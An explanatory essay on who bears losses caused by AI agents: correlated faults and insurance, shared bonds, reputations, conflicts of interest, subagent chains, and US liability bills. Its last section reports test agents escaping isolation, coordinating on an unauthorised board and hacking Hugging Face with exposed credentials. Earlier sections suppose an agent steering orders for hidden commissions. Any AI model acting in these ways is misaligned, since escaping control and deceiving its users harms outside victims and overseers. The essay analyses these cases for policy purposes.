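Suppose 1,000 firms use copies of the same purchasing agent, and each copy has a 1% chance a year of paying $1 million to a fraudster. Together, the firms lose an average of $10 million a year. If the frauds are independent, the total will usually be within a few million dollars of that. If they all stem from one fault in the model, there is a 99% chance each year that nobody loses anything and a 1% chance that the firms lose $1 billion between them.

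The difference matters a great deal to an insurer. European rules require insurers to hold enough money to survive all but the worst year in 200. The table assumes that an insurer follows this standard, covers every loss in full and pays 10% a year for its capital.

| | Independent losses | One common fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly loss | $10 million | $10 million |
| Standard deviation | $3 million | $100 million |
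| Money the insurer must have available | $19 million | $1 billion |
| Yearly premium per firm | $10,800 | $100,000 |

Few firms would pay $100,000 a year to insure against an average loss of $10,000, which helps explain why some insurers limit or exclude losses from faults that affect many firms at once. If one fault cost 1,000 firms $1 million each, and their insurer capped its payments for any single fault at $50 million, each firm would get $50,000. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has required cyber policies to exclude certain state-backed attacks, partly because one attack could produce more claims than its members could pay.

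Faulty software has already caused losses of this kind. In July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Parametrix, which insures firms against technology failures, estimated that the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion and that insurance would cover only 10% to 20% of that.

The insurer's own test can also miss a rare shared fault. If the $1 billion loss had a 0.1% chance of happening each year, it would be rarer than the one-in-200-year loss the rule covers, so an insurer could satisfy the rule without setting aside anything for it.

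Buying from two providers helps only if their agents fail for different reasons. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, warn of a "cognitive monoculture" in which many agents depend on a few underlying models. If a firm's main and backup agents run on the same model, both may pay the same fraudster.

One advantage of copies is that customers can learn from what the others find. Suppose the provider steers a single order at each of the 1,000 firms and collects $50,000 in commissions. If each firm audits 5% of its orders, it has a 95% chance of missing the steered one, and a firm that does find it may take it for an isolated mistake. But about 50 firms will find one, and if they shared their findings, they would know that the agent was at fault everywhere. Competitors may not want to show each other their purchasing records, but they could let a shared auditor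 publish the number of steered orders it finds.

### One bond, ten claims

A provider could tell each of ten firms that a $5,030 bond backs its agent, when the same bond covers all ten. If the provider then steered every order for all ten firms, it would earn $50,000 and lose the $5,030 bond. The firms would lose $100,000 in total, and each would receive $503 if the bond were divided equally.

The bond can also fail without any such plan. Once one firm has claimed it, the provider has no bond money left at stake with the other nine, and those firms may not know this.

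Lenders have long had this problem with collateral. In 2014, banks discovered that a trading company at the Chinese port of Qingdao appeared to have pledged the same metal for several loans. In the United States, a lender that takes a borrower's equipment as security usually files a public notice so the next lender can see the earlier claim. A firm that accepts a bond could similarly ask the escrow holder to confirm in writing that nobody else has a claim on the money.

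Sharing one large bond openly would save very little. A shared bond would have to be $50,000 to deter a provider from steering all 1,000 orders for ten firms, even if any firm's audit could trigger the loss of the whole amount. Ten separate bonds would total $50,300.

Under the staking scheme that Tomašev and his co-authors propose, a task counts as successful unless the customer objects within a fixed period and posts a stake that matches the agent's. A panel of human experts or AI agents settles disputes that software cannot. A two-week period for objections would be too short for a firm that reviews its orders once a month. The matching stake discourages false accusations, but also honest claims over small losses. A firm that would recover only its $100 loss by winning but forfeit $5,030 by losing should object only when it is more than 98% sure that the panel will agree.

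### Coming back under another name

A provider that has cheated its customers can close its account and open another. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) model a large number of players who meet at random and can freely take new names to discard bad reputations. Since nobody can tell an honest newcomer from a returning cheat, established players treat all newcomers badly for a while, which Friedman and Resnick call "paying dues". They prove that no other arrangement can sustain much more cooperation if players sometimes make mistakes.

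In the purchasing example, the dues would have to roughly equal the bond. A provider might have to accept $503 a month less than the usual fee for its first ten months. Abandoning a good name would then cost it about $5,030, just enough to cancel the gain from steering 100 orders. As with deferred pay, the provider has little at stake in its first month, so its customers must also give it few orders and audit most of them. Honest newcomers face the same reduced fees, limited orders and frequent audits, which are the social cost in the title.

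An entry fee would let customers trust newcomers immediately, but it would keep out those that could not afford it. Friedman and Resnick also suggest a free name that nobody can replace. A trusted body would issue each person only one name for a given market, so nobody could start again there under a new one. People could stay anonymous because encryption would prevent even the issuer from connecting a name to a person.

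This is harder to arrange for software, because anyone can copy an agent in seconds and set up a new company almost as easily. One operator could also use many names at once, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack, and have its agents recommend one another. An AI agent's identifier would therefore have to lead to the people or firms that control the agent.

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) describes proposals for identifiers that would show when an AI agent is involved in an activity, and for logs of what the agent did. A related consumer protection bill in Congress, Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, would create a Federal Trade Commission registry of trusted agents, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*.

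A registered name can mislead customers if the provider replaces the model behind its agent, because the new model inherits a good record it did not earn. This is the opposite of the problem Friedman and Resnick studied. A useful identifier would name the responsible company, the model version and the particular deployment. A victim would know from the company's name whom to sue, and the version number would help the 1,000 firms see that they had the same fault.

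### An agent with several masters

In the purchasing example, the hidden commission means that two parties pay the agent's provider. Economists call this common agency, in which several principals who want different things try to influence one agent.

The conflict can arise without any secret payment. Kolt describes two customers whose AI agents negotiate a price with each other, when the same company built and runs both agents. Suppose the buyer pays the company 40% of any savings its agent negotiates, and the seller pays it 50% of any increase in profit. If the price rises by $10, the company loses $4 from the buyer and gains $5 from the seller. It would earn more by letting the price rise, although the buyer's contract seems to reward it for keeping the price down. The buyer could discover this only by seeing the seller's contract.

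Two buyers can also want the same goods. Suppose a supplier has one batch of valves left, worth $20,000 to one firm and $12,000 to another, and both firms use the same provider. If the firms can offer the provider bonuses, the second firm would pay up to $12,000, so the first must offer about that much to get the valves. The valves go to the firm that values them most, but the provider collects roughly $12,000 for work it had already agreed to do.

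In *Common Agency*, Bernheim and Whinston (1986) analyse principals who independently set their payments to the same agent. Competition between the principals leads to an efficient choice only if, acting together, they could have obtained that choice for no more than they would have paid had they been able to observe the agent's conduct. A provider with limited liability does not meet this condition, since even a single principal had to pay it a rent of $3,000 a month to keep it honest.

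The law usually addresses conflicts of interest by imposing a duty of loyalty. As Kolt explains, an agent may not take a material benefit from a transaction it handles for its principal, or support the other side in it. An agent may serve principals with conflicting interests if they all consent, but Kolt thinks getting informed consent from thousands or millions of users would be impractical. Trustees with several beneficiaries must treat them impartially. A provider could do the same by publishing a rule for allocating scarce goods, such as first come, first served, and refusing bonuses offered for breaking it.

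Warner's draft bill would require agents to owe their users a duty of loyalty, according to a summary by the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026). Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, describes the target as "double agents", assistants that seem to work for the user but serve the platform that supplies them. If a customer used Amazon's Alexa to shop on Amazon, for example, Alexa would have to put her interests before Amazon's. Warner formally introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). A duty of loyalty would clearly forbid the $50 commission. It would be less help to the two firms that want the same valves, because the provider cannot put both first.

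### When agents hire agents

Suppose the firm's provider, A, passes the job of finding new suppliers to an agent run by company B, and B has company C check the suppliers' bank accounts. C misses a forged document, and the firm loses $32,000 to a fraudster. The firm has a contract only with A.

Tomašev and his co-authors propose that liability should follow the contracts. The firm claims from A, A claims from B, and B claims from C, and nobody can escape liability by blaming a subcontractor. Agency law similarly makes an agent that appoints a subagent responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. Kolt notes that human agents can usually appoint subagents only if they reasonably believe that the principal consents, or in an emergency when they cannot reach the principal.

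When claims pass from one party to the next, one weak contract can limit the recovery. If C has limited its liability to its $500 fee, B has $2,000 and A has $10,000, the firm can recover at most $12,500, even if C is worth billions.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* suggests a "liability firebreak" for long chains. At certain points, an agent must either accept responsibility for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask a person for new authority. If A accepts responsibility, it has good reason to choose B carefully, but A's promise is worth no more than A's $10,000 unless someone guarantees it. Stopping to ask is safer, but people who receive too many requests may approve them by habit, as the paper acknowledges. The paper also warns against putting a person in the chain merely to take the blame, and borrows the term "moral crumple zone" for that position.

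Long chains also make it hard to find out who made each decision. Suppose the firm asks for certified valves at a low price by Friday. A's agent gives B's agent the price and the deadline but leaves out the certification requirement, and B's agent buys uncertified valves. B's agent followed its instructions, and A's agent never chose a valve. A record of each handover would show which agent dropped the requirement.

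To provide such a record, each company could sign a report on the one below it and pass the report up the chain. The firm would rely on B to inspect C, perhaps because an outside body had certified B's methods. A signature proves who wrote a report and that nobody has altered it, but not that the report is true. If C admits a problem 90% of the time, and B and A each pass on bad news 90% of the time, the firm hears about only 73% of C's problems. *Intelligent AI Delegation* does not test these proposals on working agents.

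### People who signed nothing

While collecting quotations, the purchasing agent might send so many requests to a small supplier's website that the site fails for a day, costing the supplier $20,000. The supplier has to rely on the law, because it has no contract with the firm or the provider and cannot claim on the bond. A profit share does not help either, because the outage does not change the firm's measured gain.

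An AI system is not an agent in American law, since only a person or an organisation can be one. The law firm Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) explains that the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of the law, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. This makes it harder for a firm to blame its software. The article cites a 2024 case in which Air Canada argued that the chatbot on its website was responsible for its own wrong answer. The tribunal disagreed and held the airline to what the chatbot had said.

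Kolt draws principles from agency law without applying it directly to AI systems. A human agent's principal is liable for harm to outsiders if the agent acted within their actual authority or the principal later approved the act. The principal is also liable if it was negligent in selecting, training, supervising or controlling the agent. The supplier whose website failed could use a similar negligence rule against a firm that set no limit on requests and checked its agent's work once a month.

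Two features of agency law fit AI agents poorly. Negligence covers only foreseeable harm, and Kolt doubts that this limit is appropriate for unpredictable agents. Liability can also depend on how much control the principal had. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver's warning that operators could avoid liability by failing to control their AI programs. For example, a firm that never reviewed its purchasing agent might be in a better legal position than one that reviewed it every week.

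Kolt instead proposes asking who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. In the website case, the firm could have limited the number of requests, but only the provider could correct the fault for all its customers, and the provider probably has more money. Both should therefore bear some liability, and the provider should bear more.

### Terms that pass the loss to the customer

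Providers can use contracts to make customers responsible for an agent's mistakes. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the biggest developers of AI agents has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for them.

Such a term cannot take away the supplier's right to sue the provider, because the supplier never agreed to it. But it can weaken the firm's claim against the provider. If the contract also requires the firm to reimburse the provider, the firm may have to pay for the provider's fault.

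When many customers' agents share a fault, these terms put the loss on the wrong party. Suppose the agents of 1,000 firms each bring down a website, at a cost of $20,000 per website, and the provider could have prevented it all by spending $100,000. That would have been well worth spending to avoid a total loss of $20 million. But if customers bear the losses, the provider saves nothing by preventing them, and no single customer would spend $100,000 to avoid losing $20,000, even if it had access to the model. A large customer may be able to negotiate a better contract, but a small one will usually have to accept the terms or find another provider.

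### The AI Agent Accountability Act

On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced a bill that would make some of these losses harder to pass on. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* summarises its main provisions:

- The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, would apply to operators that knowingly run an AI agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss.
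- Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.
- The federal and state attorneys general could sue to stop operators and developers from committing or attempting hacking offences.

The bill addresses a gap in existing law. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act already lets victims sue over losses of at least $5,000, but Dickinson Wright points out that such laws generally require intentional or knowing conduct. That is hard to prove against a company that did not know its agent was breaking into anything.

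Without the phrase "had reason to know", a developer could protect itself by not testing what its agents can do. The standard for operators is less clear. MeriTalk's summary applies recklessness to the agent, but recklessness is normally a state of mind, which the law does not recognise in software. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, Hawley himself said that users would be liable if they deployed agents recklessly. That standard would be easier for a court to apply.

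The bill also concerns only hacking, so it would not cover a steered order or a payment to a fraudster, and probably not a website that failed under too many ordinary requests. Grande (2026) reports in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* that a separate House draft from 7 October is meant to make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue developers.

The Hawley-Murphy bill had not passed by 9 November, when Dickinson Wright's article appeared. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, writes that the senators had formally introduced it by then, while Dickinson Wright says only that they had announced it. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to start again.

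The bill's chances in the next Congress are uncertain. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, so this one would need more Republicans than Hawley. President Trump has resisted new rules for the industry and prefers what he calls "self-policing". *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the accord he and the heads of leading AI companies signed in September relies mainly on voluntary measures such as internal and external safety audits.

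### The attack on Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 raised several of these problems. Agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share code. Davis Wright Tremaine cites an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that studies AI models, which found that more than 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of the agents carried out the attack.

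The attack took place from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed it on the 16th, four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible, according to OpenAI's technical report and coverage in *Fortune*. A person who spent one minute on each of the 70,000 messages and files would need about 29 working weeks to read them all. METR's president, Chris Painter, told a Senate hearing that agents often work too fast and produce too much for detailed human supervision, and that companies use other AI systems to monitor them (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*). Kolt cautions that agents used as monitors are open to the same risks as the agents they watch.

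Attribution was fairly simple once OpenAI had examined its own systems, because it had built and was running all 700 agents, so nobody had to decide which one was to blame. Attribution is much harder from outside, as an earlier attack shows. In May 2026, hundreds of malicious packages forced RubyGems, a software registry, to suspend new sign-ups. Dickinson Wright reports that independent researchers later linked the attack to OpenAI's agents, partly because some package names contained the letters "oai". OpenAI said it was investigating.

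Identifiers might not have helped in either case, since an agent that is breaking in has no reason to show its identifier. A website could refuse agents that did not identify themselves, but OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents got past some access controls with exposed login details they had found. Identifiers are more useful for agents that behave badly during ordinary business, such as a purchasing agent that steers orders.

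OpenAI could afford to pay for extensive damage, but it is less clear what the law requires of it. Hugging Face was not part of the tests, so it had no bond to claim on. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime and unfair competition laws, arguing that a company cannot escape the consequences by saying that an AI did it. OpenAI is contesting the case and points to the technical report it published and its decisions to slow development and hold back a model. Florida's attorney general has sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman.

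Under the Hawley-Murphy bill, OpenAI would have been both developer and operator. A court would probably have had to decide whether the isolated environment was a reasonable safeguard, given what OpenAI knew about its models. But the bill could not criminalize the July attack, because the American constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws.

The outcome could be much worse for a victim if the agents belonged to a provider's customers. Suppose 700 small firms each ran one of the attacking agents, under terms that made them solely responsible, and the victim lost $7 million. If each firm owed an equal share, the victim would have to identify all 700 and sue each for $10,000, which might not cover the cost of the lawsuit. To recover the whole sum from the developer, the victim would have to show that the developer's safeguards were inadequate, using records that the developer holds.
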